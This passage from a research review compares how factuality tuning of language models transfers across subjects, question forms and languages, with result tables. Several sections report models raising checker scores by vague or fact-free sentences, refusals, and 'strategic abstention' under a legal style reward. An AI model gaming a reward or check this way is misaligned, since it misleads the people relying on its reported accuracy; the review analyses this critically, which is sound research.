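|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
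| Mistral-7B | Biographies | 29.6 | 76.6 | 68.6 | 56.8 | 53.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Plots | 13.6 | 59.7 | 70.9 | 54.1 | 52.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Medical terms | 34.6 | 53.6 | 52.0 | 68.8 | 41.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | Biographies | 31.6 | 65.9 | 55.2 | 49.2 | 42.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | Plots | 47.4 | 53.2 | 59.2 | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | Medical terms | 33.2 | 49.2 | 45.2 | 65.1 | 41.2 |

Training Mistral on biographies raised its precision by 19 points on medical terms, a little over half the gain from medical training, and by 46 points on film plots. The external filter gave almost the same results, 52.9 percent on medical terms and 58.8 percent on plots.

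The gain on plots calls for some caution because untuned Mistral scores so low. Mistral and Llama-2 start within two points of each other on biographies and medical terms, but 34 points apart on plots. Even the random filter raises Mistral's plot score to 52.1 percent. Something about the untuned model's plot summaries, perhaps their format, seems to have made its score unusually low in a way that almost any further training would fix.

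Llama-2 did not share the general improvement. Its precision on plots was 47.4 percent before training on medical terms, and afterward it was 46.4 percent with the probe and 38.2 percent with the external filter. The probe result varied by about six points between training runs, so it is consistent with no change. The drop with the filter is probably real. The filter-trained model also declined 36 percent of the plot prompts, and its remaining summaries averaged fewer than eight claims, down from 21.

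### How much comes from writing less

Mistral made an average of about 66 claims per medical explanation before training and 24 after training on probe-filtered biographies. Multiplying these averages by the precision scores gives a rough estimate that supported claims fell from 23 to 13 per answer and unsupported ones from 43 to 11. The model therefore lost about three unsupported claims for every supported one, whereas random deletion would have removed fewer than two. The cut was selective, but it left the explanations with little more than half as many correct facts.

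Abstention also carried over from plots to biographies. After training on externally filtered plots, Mistral declined to write 50 percent of the biographies, up from 1 percent before training. Its precision of 67.9 percent looks close to the in-domain result, but it wrote only half the biographies.

The random filter shows how much precision a model can gain without selection for accuracy. On biographies, it raised Mistral's precision from 29.6 to 53.4 percent, about half of the probe's gain. On medical terms, it achieved only about a fifth of the probe's gain. The random filter doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of length, because the number of claims it keeps depends on how many survive the other filters. When that number is zero, the example presumably becomes a refusal, and the model learns to decline questions about people it knows poorly. Consistent with this, Mistral declined to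 write 28.5 percent of biographies after random filtering and 29.3 percent after probe filtering.

Newman and colleagues used this control only in-domain. Testing transfer from biographies to medicine would require a model trained on randomly filtered biographies and tested on medical terms. The models in the last column of the table are a rough substitute, though they have the advantage of training on the right subject. The biography-trained models still beat them on medical terms, by 12.5 points for Mistral and 8 for Llama-2. The Llama-2 result is particularly informative because shorter answers can't explain it. The biography-trained model made about 28 claims per answer, while the randomly filtered one made fewer than 14.

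The evidence for transfer in other directions is weaker. Mistral trained on medical terms beats the random filter by only about three points on biographies and two on plots, and Llama-2 trained on biographies beats it by under three on plots. The results support some transfer of accuracy from biographies to medicine, but not a general rule that training on any one subject makes a model more accurate on the rest.

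Part of what transfers may be vagueness. The probe-filtered training text was less accurate than the externally filtered text (73 to 86 percent of its claims had support, for these two models), yet it usually produced more accurate models. The claims that only the probe accepted were shorter and less specific than those that only the external filter accepted. For the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer, the probe alone accepted "Raumer published books," while the external filter alone accepted a claim naming one of his major works. Two annotators rated the detail of 100 biographies that Mistral wrote after in-domain training, and the average was 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 2. One biography that scored 0 said only that Gregor Wentzel "was born and is known for his work," which contains no error but is useless to a reader.

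The checker, MiniCheck, agreed with human labels on 83 percent of about 3,000 claims, but all of them came from biographies, so its error rate on plots and medicine is unknown. The medical prompt also asks for an expert-level paragraph with numerical details, which the Wikipedia article may lack.

### From encyclopedic questions to biographies

Gu and colleagues used Mask-DPO to train a model on encyclopedic questions and tested it on biographies, the reverse of the usual direction. Their training set has 2,682 topics with three questions each. A typical question is "What is a hei-tiki?" (a Māori pendant). The model writes 32 answers to each question, and ANAH-v2 checks every sentence. The answers with the highest and lowest shares of correct sentences form the preference pair.

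Ordinary DPO would then raise the probability of everything in the preferred answer, including its mistakes. The mask removes this side effect. An answer's log ratio is a sum over its sentences $s_1, s_2, \ldots$, so single sentences can drop out of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{i\in C_w}\log\rho(s_i)-\sum_{j\in E_l}\log\rho(s_j)\Big]\Big)\Big],\qquad \rho(s_i)=\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}$$

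$C_w$ contains the correct sentences of the preferred answer, and $E_l$ contains the wrong sentences of the rejected one. $s_{<i}$ means all the sentences before $s_i$, and the other symbols are the same as in the DPO formula. If both answers have five sentences, with one mistake in the preferred answer and three in the rejected one, ordinary DPO trains the model to make all five preferred sentences more likely and all five rejected sentences less likely. Mask-DPO does this only for the four correct sentences in the preferred answer and the three wrong ones in the rejected answer. The mistake in the preferred answer stays in the text as context for later sentences, but training no longer rewards it directly.

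On encyclopedic questions about unseen topics, the mask raised the score from 68.4 to 77.5 percent under ANAH-v2 and from 23.4 to 25.6 under FActScore. On biographies, the masked version also improved the score but lost over a quarter of the correct claims. Gu and colleagues did not run the unmasked version there, so this gain can't be attributed to the mask, especially since FactTune gained nearly as much without one.

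The score can also rise without any added facts. The checker, ANAH-v2, gives each sentence one of four labels, and a sentence with no facts counts as free of hallucination. The published sample of a tuned answer closes with a remark that the answer was hopefully helpful, which raises the score as much as a correct fact does.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* has a similar design. It trains on 7,993 questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for long explanations, and its four test sets include biographies. Training on such broad data does little to reinforce habits that suit only biographies.

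### More topics or more questions

Gu and colleagues also varied the amount of training data by cutting either the number of topics or the number of questions per topic. The scores below are for the 177 encyclopedic test questions, judged by ANAH-v2. The starting model scored 49.2 percent.

| Topics | Questions per topic | Training questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 894 | 3 | 2,682 | 65.0% |
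| 2,682 | 1 | 2,682 | 69.0% |
| 1,788 | 3 | 5,364 | 71.6% |
| 2,682 | 2 | 5,364 | 73.0% |
| 2,682 | 3 | 8,046 | 77.5% |

Covering more topics works better for the same number of questions. The advantage is 4 points with 2,682 questions and 1.5 points with 5,364, though the smaller difference could easily be chance in a test of this size. The first 894 topics provide more than half of the total gain. A developer with a fixed budget for checking answers should probably spread it over many topics, but these results all come from one dataset and from the checker that chose the training pairs. Gu and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on biographies, which would have been a better test of transfer.

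### The topic-graph hypothesis

To explain why training on some topics helps with others, Gu and colleagues propose that a model stores topics in something like a graph. Topics that the model represents similarly lie close together, and it tends to confuse their facts. It might answer a question about one Polynesian carving with details about another. On this view, factuality tuning separates a topic from its neighbours, which makes answers about the neighbours more accurate too. Each model has its own graph, which depends on what the model learned in pre-training.

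If the hypothesis is right, training on nearby topics should help more than training on distant ones. Gu and colleagues measured distance using the model's hidden states. They assigned each training topic to the closest test topic, split each cluster into a near half and a far half, and trained one model on all the near halves and another on all the far halves.

When its own representations defined the distance between topics, Llama-3.1-8B scored 73.4 percent after training on near topics and 68.9 percent after training on far ones. When another model's representations defined the distance, the difference shrank to less than a point, about the same as between two random halves. InternLM2-7B showed a similar but weaker pattern, with a difference of 2.4 points under its own representations and 0.7 to 1.3 points under the others. This is reasonable evidence that proximity matters and that the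 relevant kind of proximity differs between models.

However, proximity explains only a small part of the gain. Tuning on the far topics alone raised Llama's score from 49.2 to 68.9 percent, about four fifths of the improvement from tuning on the near ones. The far topics may not be very far, since both halves come from the same set of encyclopedic questions. Even so, most of the gain seems to come from something that hardly depends on distance, such as a general habit of omitting doubtful details or a style that the checker scores highly.

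Newman and colleagues' results are similarly mixed. In both of their models, training on biographies or film plots improves the other more than training on medical terms improves either. This may be because biographies and plots are more alike, or because the training sets differ in size, covering 7,207 people, 2,257 titles and only 500 medical terms. Biography training still improves answers about medicine, even though the two subjects are not closely related.

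A second experiment tests whether tuning changes the knowledge stored in the model or only which answers it tends to give. The model generates up to 256 answers to each question, and ANAH-v2 picks the best. If tuning only makes good answers more likely, the untuned model should match the tuned one when given enough attempts.

| Answers to choose from | Untuned | Mask-DPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
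| 1 | 47.8% | 70.7% | 22.9 |
| 16 | 73.4% | 89.8% | 16.4 |
| 64 | 76.9% | 92.8% | 15.9 |
| 256 | 81.0% | 94.1% | 13.1 |

Gu and colleagues conclude that the scores do not converge and that tuning must therefore have changed the model's internal knowledge. But in their results, the difference between the scores falls by more than 40 percent, and the untuned model with 16 attempts already beats the tuned model with one. However, scores near 100 percent leave little room for a large difference, and at 256 attempts the tuned model's remaining error is less than a third of the untuned model's.

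Neither reading establishes that the model's knowledge changed. The same checker supplied the reward, picked the best answers and scored them. A model that had only learned to write safer sentences, or sentences without facts, would keep its lead however many attempts each model was given. A better test would ask both models for the same specific facts, so that neither could improve its score by making easier claims.

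Gu and colleagues offer further support for the graph hypothesis. After training, the entities mentioned in preferred answers had moved closer to the topic in the model's representations, and those in rejected answers had moved away. But they measured this on 200 of the training pairs, where DPO acts directly on those words. For the hypothesis to hold, the same shift must also occur on topics outside the training set.

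### A comparison from outside factuality

Transfer between domains is a problem for preference training in general. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. They scored the models by how often GPT-5-nano preferred the model's summary to a human-written one, which measures overall quality rather than accuracy.

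| Llama-3.1-8B | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| Supervised on Reddit | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| Then DPO on Reddit preferences | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| Then GRPO on Reddit preferences | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |

The gap between domains is more than eight times as large after DPO as after GRPO, and Karouzos and colleagues describe DPO as over-specialized. Yet the two models do about equally well on news, where DPO added 22 points over the supervised model and GRPO added 23. The gap differs because DPO also added 30 points on Reddit posts, while GRPO added only three. A model can therefore transfer well and still show a large gap, and for a developer who cares about news summaries, the gain on news is the more useful number. Likewise, when a factuality study reports that a tuned model does much better on biographies than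 on medicine, the model may still have improved substantially on medicine, and the gain there is the better measure of transfer.

The study also separates the effect of label quality from that of subject. Using a stronger model to supply the preferred summaries of Reddit posts raised the DPO score on news from 58.1 to 62.9 percent, while using it to supply preferred summaries of news articles raised the score to 78.5 percent. With only a tenth of the synthetic news data, the score was 77.1 percent. If factuality tuning behaves similarly, a few hundred checked medical answers might improve factuality in medicine more than a better checker for biographies would. This is a conjecture, because the judge's scores depend heavily on style, and a model can learn a style from far fewer examples than it needs to learn facts. About 10 percent of the summaries from the model trained on synthetic news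 data followed one template that began with "The article discusses."

A general-purpose judge can also miss failures that matter in the new domain. Karouzos and colleagues trained models on an engineering forum and tested them on a cooking forum, where the models' performance did not appear to drop. A second judge, told to penalize answers with the wrong kind of expertise, scored the models trained only on engineering three to four points lower.

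### Law and specialist medicine

In recent work on law and medicine, researchers mostly assume that the reward has to cover the specialist field and build a new checker for it, without comparing the resulting model with one tuned on general questions.

Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, defined a legal counterpart to factual precision that counts a cited statute as correct only if its name, number and content all match a reference. Citing Section 302 instead of Section 303 is an error even if the rule itself is right, whereas FActScore might well give partial credit. After supervised training and several rounds of a modified DPO, their model got only 38 percent of its citations fully right, but they report that this is significantly better than much larger general models, including Llama 3.1 405B and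 GPT-4o.

Among the other scores, the relevance of the cited statutes improved by 37 percent over the base model, while the truthfulness of the legal claims improved by less than 7 percent. A model can evidently learn to cite suitable law much faster than it learns to state it correctly, and a reward based only on citations would not measure the difference.

Hu and colleagues took their preferred answers from outside the model being trained, using a language model and a database of real statutes. In other studies, answers from the model itself worked better. When Gu and colleagues generated preferred answers with a reference document in the prompt, the score on encyclopedic questions fell from 49.2 to 39.4 percent, much as in the FLAME pilot on biographies. Newman and colleagues likewise found that training Llama-2 on Wikipedia's own plot summaries lowered its precision on plots from 47.4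 to 25.8 percent.

The legal project's different goal may explain the choice. It tries to teach the model the text of the law, adds an ordinary imitation loss to do so, and generates training questions from provisions that existing data missed. The provisions in the test probably overlap with those in training. This is reasonable for a legal assistant, since a country has a finite set of statutes, but it means the score reflects memorized law more than accuracy that would transfer to other subjects.

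A badly chosen domain reward can sharply reduce accuracy. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained with GRPO on surface features of legal writing, such as citations, Latin terms and formal structure. The reward rose steadily while accuracy on yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50.0 to 7.2 percent. Guessing would get about half of a balanced set right, so the model must mostly have stopped giving usable answers, which the paper's subtitle calls strategic abstention. Because this reward never checked facts, the result isn't evidence against factuality tuning. It does show that rewarding specialized style is no substitute for checking facts, and that the reward curve alone can't reveal a drop in accuracy.

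In medicine, recent systems still check claims one by one, but against medical sources instead of Wikipedia. *G-CARL* (2026), which trains models to explain medical reports to patients, checks claims against drug labels, textbooks and clinical guidelines. Many of the claims, such as what caused an abnormal result, can't be checked against the patient's report. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) also retrieves evidence from medical databases, on the grounds that a checker relying on its own memory makes errors about rare conditions and can be out of date. FactTune's confidence score has the same weakness, since it also relies on what a model remembers.

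A new reward also can't make up for missing knowledge. *MedLLM* (2026) applied DPO to a medical model with only about 100 million parameters. Training sharply widened the difference in probability between correct and incorrect answers but hardly changed accuracy. That can happen when training widens the gap in pairs the model already ranked correctly but rarely reverses the order of the others.

Moving to a new subject may require changing the evidence more than retraining a model to check answers against it. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models could pick the better of two answers when given the retrieved legal passages. Training on general preference pairs, with no legal data, improved both models tested on a benchmark built from the criminal law of Victoria, Australia. Adding legal pairs and balancing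 answer lengths raised the best result to 25.6 points above the baseline. Training mainly on Victorian law also raised accuracy by 16.2 points on questions about American housing statutes.

The Victorian test has only 156 pairs, so each score is uncertain by six to eight points either way. The study also evaluates the judges without using them to tune a model that answers questions. Still, it suggests that comparing an answer with a passage is a fairly general skill, provided the passage comes from the right body of law. A developer moving factuality tuning into a new field should start by replacing the reference documents, then spot-check whether the existing checker works with them.

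There is even less direct evidence for science. LongFact and similar collections mix scientific topics with others, but no published study seems to measure separately how much a model tuned on biographies improves on specialist questions in fields such as chemistry or physics.

### Other languages

Even on the same subject, a model can lack much of the knowledge that factuality tuning relies on when it answers in another language. *CCL-XCoT* (2025) found that about 85 percent of answers in English were free of hallucinations, compared with about 24 percent in languages with little training data. Larger models and more data did not eliminate the gap. Factuality tuning in English might make a model somewhat more cautious in these languages, but caution alone would mainly produce more refusals. *CCL-XCoT* aligns the model's representations across languages and has it transfer its reasoning from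 English, which improved answers in all three languages tested, including Tamil.

A model's probabilities also seem to separate true claims from false ones less well outside English. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) measures this separation, then trains the model so that the signal for a claim in another language matches the signal for the same claim in English. Methods that select training text by the model's own confidence, as the probes do, would presumably need such a correction to work equally well in both languages.

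Transfer is easier when the prompt contains everything the answer needs. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) trained a translation model to avoid output that departs from the source text. On translation from English into French, Italian and Spanish, which the tuning did not cover, the hallucination rate fell from 0.273 percent to 0.03 percent with almost no loss of quality. The model always has the source sentence when translating, so staying close to it works in any language the model can write. A closed-book question about a Tamil poet comes with no source text. PKUE, a method tested for transfer from Chinese to English, is closer to the closed-book case, but its test also changes the form of the question.

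## New question forms: short answers, false premises and multiple choice

Tuning a model on biographies does little for its accuracy on short factual questions, and it can make the model much worse at noticing a mistake in a question. The most detailed evidence comes from *Beyond Under-Alignment*, a 2024 preprint published in 2025 in the Findings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. Another team later reran three earlier factuality methods and also found little benefit for short questions. Transfer from short questions to biographies seems to work somewhat better.

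### Five algorithms and four tests

*Beyond Under-Alignment* trained two chat models from Meta, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with five algorithms, including DPO. Each model learned from preference pairs built from its own biographies of popular celebrities, much as in FactTune. There were 2,730 pairs for Llama-2 and 2,777 for Llama-3.

The other four change DPO's loss. Let $\Delta=\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)$, in the notation of the DPO formula, be the gap that training has opened between the preferred and the rejected answer. For three of the algorithms, the loss on one pair depends only on this gap:

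$$\text{DPO: } -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)\qquad \text{RSO: } \max(0,\,1-\gamma\Delta)\qquad \text{IPO: } \Big(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^{2}$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training keeps widening it. RSO, in the simplified form the team used, stops widening the gap once it reaches $1/\gamma$. IPO's target is a gap of exactly $1/(2\tau)$, and it penalizes a larger one, which is meant to prevent overfitting. The constants $\gamma$ and $\tau$ play a role similar to $\beta$. CPO drops the reference model and adds an ordinary imitation loss on the preferred answer. KTO normally learns from single answers labelled desirable or undesirable, but the team used a simplified version that takes pairs.

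The tests consist of 44 new biographies, 100 open-ended requests from the FAVA collection, 986 questions with false premises and 946 short questions about particular entities. One false-premise question asks why Albert Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics. Einstein received the 1921 prize in 1922, and Niels Bohr won the 1922 prize. A response that explains the photoelectric effect may contain only true facts about Einstein's work but still leave the false premise uncorrected.

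The table gives FActScore precision for the two kinds of long answer and accuracy for the two kinds of question, all in percent.

| Model and training | Biographies | FAVA | False premises | Short questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, untuned | 82.1 | 60.4 | 23.0 | 68.1 |
| DPO | 87.4 | 62.4 | 36.2 | 65.1 |
| IPO | 85.7 | 64.3 | 37.0 | 64.7 |
| KTO | 82.9 | 61.3 | 44.0 | 60.9 |
| CPO | 89.2 | 62.3 | 34.5 | 67.4 |
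| RSO | 87.6 | 62.2 | 35.8 | 65.1 |
| Llama-3, untuned | 86.4 | 69.1 | 82.9 | 74.3 |
| DPO | 91.9 | 72.3 | 56.0 | 70.2 |
| IPO | 82.8 | 68.1 | 85.8 | 56.2 |
| KTO | 86.2 | 69.2 | 65.9 | 74.0 |
| CPO | 91.3 | 71.4 | 59.9 | 67.2 |
| RSO | 89.8 | 70.9 | 47.3 | 70.8 |

Long answers mostly improved, even on new subjects. DPO raised Llama-3's precision by 5.6 points on biographies and 3.2 on FAVA. Correct claims per FAVA answer rose from 27.0 to 29.2 while wrong ones fell from 12.0 to 10.8, so the gain didn't come from writing less. With only 100 prompts, though, a gain of three points could be due to chance.

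Accuracy on short questions fell in all ten runs. Many of the drops were only three or four points, which could be chance in a single comparison of this size. The consistency across all ten runs is more persuasive, although the five runs on each model are compared with the same baseline score. The published accuracy figures also don't separate wrong answers from refusals, so the tuned models may have refused more often rather than given more wrong answers.

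The changes in false-premise accuracy are much larger and go in opposite directions for the two models. DPO raised Llama-2's accuracy by 13 points and lowered Llama-3's by 27. These changes seem to have little to do with how well the biography training worked. KTO hardly changed either model's biography score, yet it raised Llama-2's false-premise accuracy by 21 points and lowered Llama-3's by 17. Perhaps Llama-3 became less likely to object to questions because every training prompt was a reasonable request, but that wouldn't explain why Llama-2 improved.

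Two of the Llama-3 runs, IPO and KTO, are poor tests of transfer because they didn't improve the model's biographies. The other three algorithms did, but each lowered the model's scores, by 3 to 7 points on short questions and by 23 to 36 points on questions with false premises.

The paper reports a maximum performance drop of 8.47 percent, which greatly understates the losses on individual tests. The figure is the fall in Llama-3's average across all four tests after RSO training, from 78.18 to 69.71. That average combines a higher score on biographies with a loss of more than 35 points on false premises. The false-premise test also affects whether DPO appears to help or harm overall. DPO raises the four-test average by 4.4 points for Llama-2 and lowers it by 5.6 for Llama-3, but if the false-premise test is excluded, the average rises by about 1.5 points for both.

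### Too little change or the wrong kind

The researchers considered two explanations for the poor results outside biography. In under-alignment, the tuning is so superficial that the model behaves much as it did before tuning when the prompts change. In over-alignment, the model has learned incidental features of the training pairs that alter its behaviour in unwanted ways. For example, it might have learned that vague praise is safe in a biography, and so answer a question about Einstein's contributions by calling his insights unparalleled. The remedy for under-alignment is a stronger signal about accuracy, whereas over-alignment requires removing the misleading features from the training pairs.

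To decide between the explanations, the team measured how much tuning had changed the model's choice of words. They had the tuned model write an answer, then gave the untuned model the text before each token (a word or part of a word). A token counted as shifted if the untuned model ranked it lower than the tuned model did. Shifted tokens were only about a third as common on FAVA as on biographies, and the team concluded that under-alignment was the main cause.

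This is reasonable evidence about the tests it covers, but the analysis includes only Llama-2, on biographies and FAVA. Llama-2's FAVA score rose slightly under every algorithm, which is consistent with a small change in wording. The losses occurred on the two kinds of short question, which the analysis doesn't cover.

Llama-3's accuracy on false-premise questions fell from 82.9 to 56.0 percent, so at least 265 of the 986 answers must have changed from right to wrong. Under-alignment can't explain this, because an under-aligned model would behave much as it did before tuning. By the study's definitions, the result looks more like over-alignment.

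Counting shifted tokens is also of little use for short answers, where a single token can decide the result. A reply to the Einstein question that begins with "Actually" will probably correct the year, while one that begins with "He" will probably accept it. After that first word, either model could continue in the same way, with few further shifts.

Another experiment in the study is evidence against under-alignment as the explanation for the results on short questions. As the team trained Llama-2 on more biography pairs, its scores on biographies and FAVA soon stopped improving, while its accuracy on short questions dropped sharply. If the only problem were that tuning had too little effect on short questions, more training shouldn't have lowered accuracy on them.

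Training on pairs with a clearer difference in accuracy didn't reliably help either. The team grouped the pairs by the gap between their two FActScore values and trained on equal numbers from each group. Training on pairs with gaps of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 gave better results outside biography than training on pairs with larger gaps. The researchers suggest that a large gap measured against Wikipedia may not correspond to the model's knowledge.

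### Pairs about single facts

*Beyond Under-Alignment* proposes a remedy, APEFT, that adds preference pairs about single facts. ChatGPT splits the training biographies into atomic claims, such as "Tom Cruise was born in 1962." The model being tuned judges whether each claim is true or false several times, with random sampling. If it is always right or always wrong, the claim is left out. If its judgements vary, the claim counts as potentially known, and a correct judgement becomes the preferred answer and an incorrect one the rejected answer. APEFT mixes the resulting 2,063 pairs per model with the biography pairs.

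For comparison, the team made another set of pairs from trivia questions about the same celebrities, again choosing questions that the model answered inconsistently. Both additions improved short answers, but they had very different effects on false premises, as two of the algorithms show for Llama-3:

| Llama-3 | Biographies | FAVA | False premises | Short questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
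| Untuned | 86.4 | 69.1 | 82.9 | 74.3 | 78.2 |
| DPO, biography pairs | 91.9 | 72.3 | 56.0 | 70.2 | 72.6 |
| DPO, with trivia pairs | 91.8 | 71.7 | 50.2 | 77.9 | 72.9 |
| DPO, with single-fact pairs | 90.7 | 69.5 | 67.3 | 77.3 | 76.2 |
| CPO, biography pairs | 91.3 | 71.4 | 59.9 | 67.2 | 72.5 |
| CPO, with trivia pairs | 91.0 | 69.4 | 56.5 | 79.5 | 74.1 |
| CPO, with single-fact pairs | 90.2 | 69.6 | 92.4 | 75.4 | 81.9 |

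Adding trivia pairs raised accuracy on short questions above that of the untuned model, for both models and all five algorithms. It also lowered accuracy on false-premise questions in every run, compared with biography pairs alone. This is probably because a trivia question always has an answer, so the model is trained to supply one. Training it to judge whether claims are true also trains it to reject false ones. The form of the training question therefore seems to matter a great deal, even when the questions are about the same people.

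Single-fact pairs raised the average over the four tests in all ten runs, by between 0.1 and 9.5 points. But on Llama-3, the models trained with DPO and RSO still averaged below the untuned model. All five Llama-3 models also scored lower on FAVA than they did with biography pairs alone, so their short answers improved while their long ones got somewhat worse. On Llama-2, FAVA improved in every run, but false-premise accuracy fell in three of the five.

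Llama-3 tuned with KTO on single-fact pairs scored 96.8 percent on false-premise questions, well above its untuned score. This result also needs some caution, because every question in that test has a false premise, and a model that objected to everything would score 100 percent. The short questions provide a partial check, since a model that rejected sound questions would lose accuracy there, and the tuned model's accuracy rose from 74.3 to 77.4 percent. A stricter test would pair each false-premise question with a corrected version, such as one asking why Einstein won the 1921 prize.

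Some of the exact figures are also uncertain. The published results for biographies after IPO training with trivia pairs are identical for Llama-2 and Llama-3, including the claim counts. Another set of three FAVA figures appears in two rows. These are probably copying errors, though they don't affect the large differences on false premises.

### Training on short questions

If biography training does little for short questions, a developer could train on short questions directly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with a method called PKUE in *Exploring the Generalizability of Factual Hallucination Mitigation via Enhancing Precise Knowledge Utilization*. They compared it with three earlier methods, all of which include training on open-ended requests such as biographies.

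The researchers first built FactualBench, a set of 181,176 Chinese questions in 21 subject areas. GPT-4 wrote the questions from popular entries in Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia, and supplied a standard answer for each. A typical question is in what year engineers made the first microwave quantum amplifier (1954). The researchers kept 3,462 questions for testing, corrected the poor ones by hand, and made sure no test question came from an entry used in training.

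In PKUE, the model answers each training question eight times with random sampling. A program checks each answer against the standard one, and DPO then trains the model to prefer the correct answers over the incorrect ones. The reward is simpler than FActScore because each answer depends on one fact, and the model can't improve its score by writing about something else. The reward also gives the model no reason to abstain, since the checker marks "I don't know" as incorrect.

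The main experiment used 24,000 of the questions to train Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Baichuan1-Chat, two models proficient in Chinese. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues retrained the same models with FLAME, FactTune (in its FActScore version) and Self-Eval-SKT, in which the model learns to check its own claims.

The next table shows the change in each score, in points, from the untuned model. FactualBench questions call for short answers. The models also write their own answers to TruthfulQA, which is in English, and HalluQA, a Chinese counterpart. CMMLU is a multiple-choice test in Chinese. In HaluEval, the model judges whether a given answer contains a hallucination. AlignBench tests general skills such as mathematics and writing, and its ten-point scores are multiplied by ten here.

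| Model and method | FactualBench | TruthfulQA | HalluQA | CMMLU | HaluEval | AlignBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, FLAME | −1.1 | −2.3 | +3.6 | −0.7 | −0.6 | +1.1 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2, FactTune | 0.0 | +1.7 | +4.0 | −0.7 | −1.5 | −2.0 | +0.24 |
| Qwen2, Self-Eval-SKT | −3.0 | +5.2 | +4.2 | −0.6 | −2.9 | −2.5 | +0.09 |
| Qwen2, PKUE | +2.5 | +1.7 | +3.3 | +1.3 | +1.7 | +2.7 | +2.22 |
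| Baichuan1, FLAME | +2.9 | −0.6 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +0.9 | +1.8 | +0.92 |
| Baichuan1, FactTune | +2.2 | +1.7 | −1.1 | +0.1 | +0.6 | −7.4 | −0.66 |
| Baichuan1, Self-Eval-SKT | +0.2 | +5.9 | +1.3 | +0.4 | −0.1 | −2.0 | +0.95 |
| Baichuan1, PKUE | +9.1 | +3.6 | +6.4 | +1.3 | +0.3 | +2.7 | +3.90 |

PKUE improved every score, while the older methods changed the averages by less than a point. The results don't support the paper's claim that the older methods generally reduce factuality, advanced skills and helpfulness. More than half of their 30 results on the five factual tests are gains. FactTune's average on Baichuan1 fell only because its AlignBench score dropped, and its factual scores rose by 0.7 points on average. FLAME improved AlignBench scores on both models. On AlpacaEval, a seventh test that compares each tuned model's helpfulness with its starting model's, five of the six retrained models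 won more than half the comparisons. On Qwen2, FLAME won 68 percent and PKUE won 58 percent.

The comparison also favours PKUE. FactualBench is in-domain for PKUE, and four of the six tests in the average are in Chinese, the language of its training questions. The older methods presumably used English prompts, as in the original studies. PKUE still gained more on average over the five tests other than FactualBench, with increases of 2.2 points on Qwen2 and 2.9 on Baichuan1, while the older methods' changes ranged from −1.2 to +1.1. One of the older methods' figures is doubtful because Self-Eval-SKT trains on part of TruthfulQA, and the researchers scored it on the remaining questions but took the baseline from the full set.

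This retest of FLAME and FactTune is useful because a different group ran it, but that group had an interest in the result because it used them as baselines for its own method. The results broadly agree with *Beyond Under-Alignment* on transfer from biographies to short questions, in that no model improved by much. FactTune left Qwen2's accuracy on FactualBench unchanged and raised Baichuan1's by two points, while DPO on biography pairs lowered the two Llama models' scores on short questions by three to four points.

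### From short answers to long ones

Zhang and colleagues also tested both kinds of training on biographies of 100 celebrities and on SimpleQA's short questions. The older methods raised the biography score by about 5 to 7 points but left SimpleQA accuracy within 0.4 points of the untuned models'. PKUE, which wasn't trained on any biographies, raised the biography score by 2.6 points on Qwen2 (41 percent of FactTune's gain) and 3.5 points on Baichuan1 (70 percent). On FactualBench, FactTune achieved none of PKUE's gain for Qwen2 and about a quarter of it for Baichuan1.

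Training on short questions may therefore transfer to long answers better than the reverse. A reward for short answers trains recall, which writing a biography also requires, rather than the habit of leaving out doubtful facts. However, the biography test is small and the published scores don't include claim counts, so some of the improvement could come from shorter biographies.

Results were similar on two slightly newer models. PKUE raised the average over the six tests by 2.3 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 4.4 on Llama-3.1-8B, and it raised each model's biography score by about three points. This comparison did not include the older methods. Llama-3.1's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 2.3 to 5.9 percent, or about 157 more correct answers out of 4,326. Since the training discourages "I don't know", the model may also have attempted more questions and given more wrong answers.

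The FLAME pilot left open whether unfamiliar facts or some other difference between the paired answers caused the harm, and another experiment bears on this question. Zhang and colleagues trained Baichuan1 to prefer GPT-4's standard answers to its own, and its accuracy on FactualBench fell from 48.2 to 5.4 percent. When both the preferred and the rejected answers came from GPT-4, accuracy was 49.1 percent. The standard answers contained the same facts in both runs, so unfamiliar facts can't explain the drop by themselves. The model probably learned to imitate superficial features that distinguished GPT-4's answers from its own. The same may have happened in the pilot, although Zhang and colleagues tested short answers, not biographies.

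Pairs from the model's own answers worked best, even when the checker was unreliable. GPT-4 re-examined 20,000 of Qwen2's training pairs and found the preferred answer better in 46 percent, equally good in 50 percent, and worse in 4 percent. Training on 10,000 pairs with few such errors produced an average gain of 1.2 points, compared with 0.3 points for a set in which 70 percent of the pairs had no difference in correctness. Developers may gain more from improving the checker than from collecting extra pairs.

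### From Chinese questions to English ones

PKUE's training questions are in Chinese, so its English results also test transfer between languages. On TruthfulQA, accuracy rose by 1.7 points for Qwen2, 3.6 for Baichuan1, and 1.8 for both Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1. The individual gains are uncertain, since 1.7 points on 817 questions is only 14 more correct answers, but all four models improved. On HaluEval, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 2.5 points.

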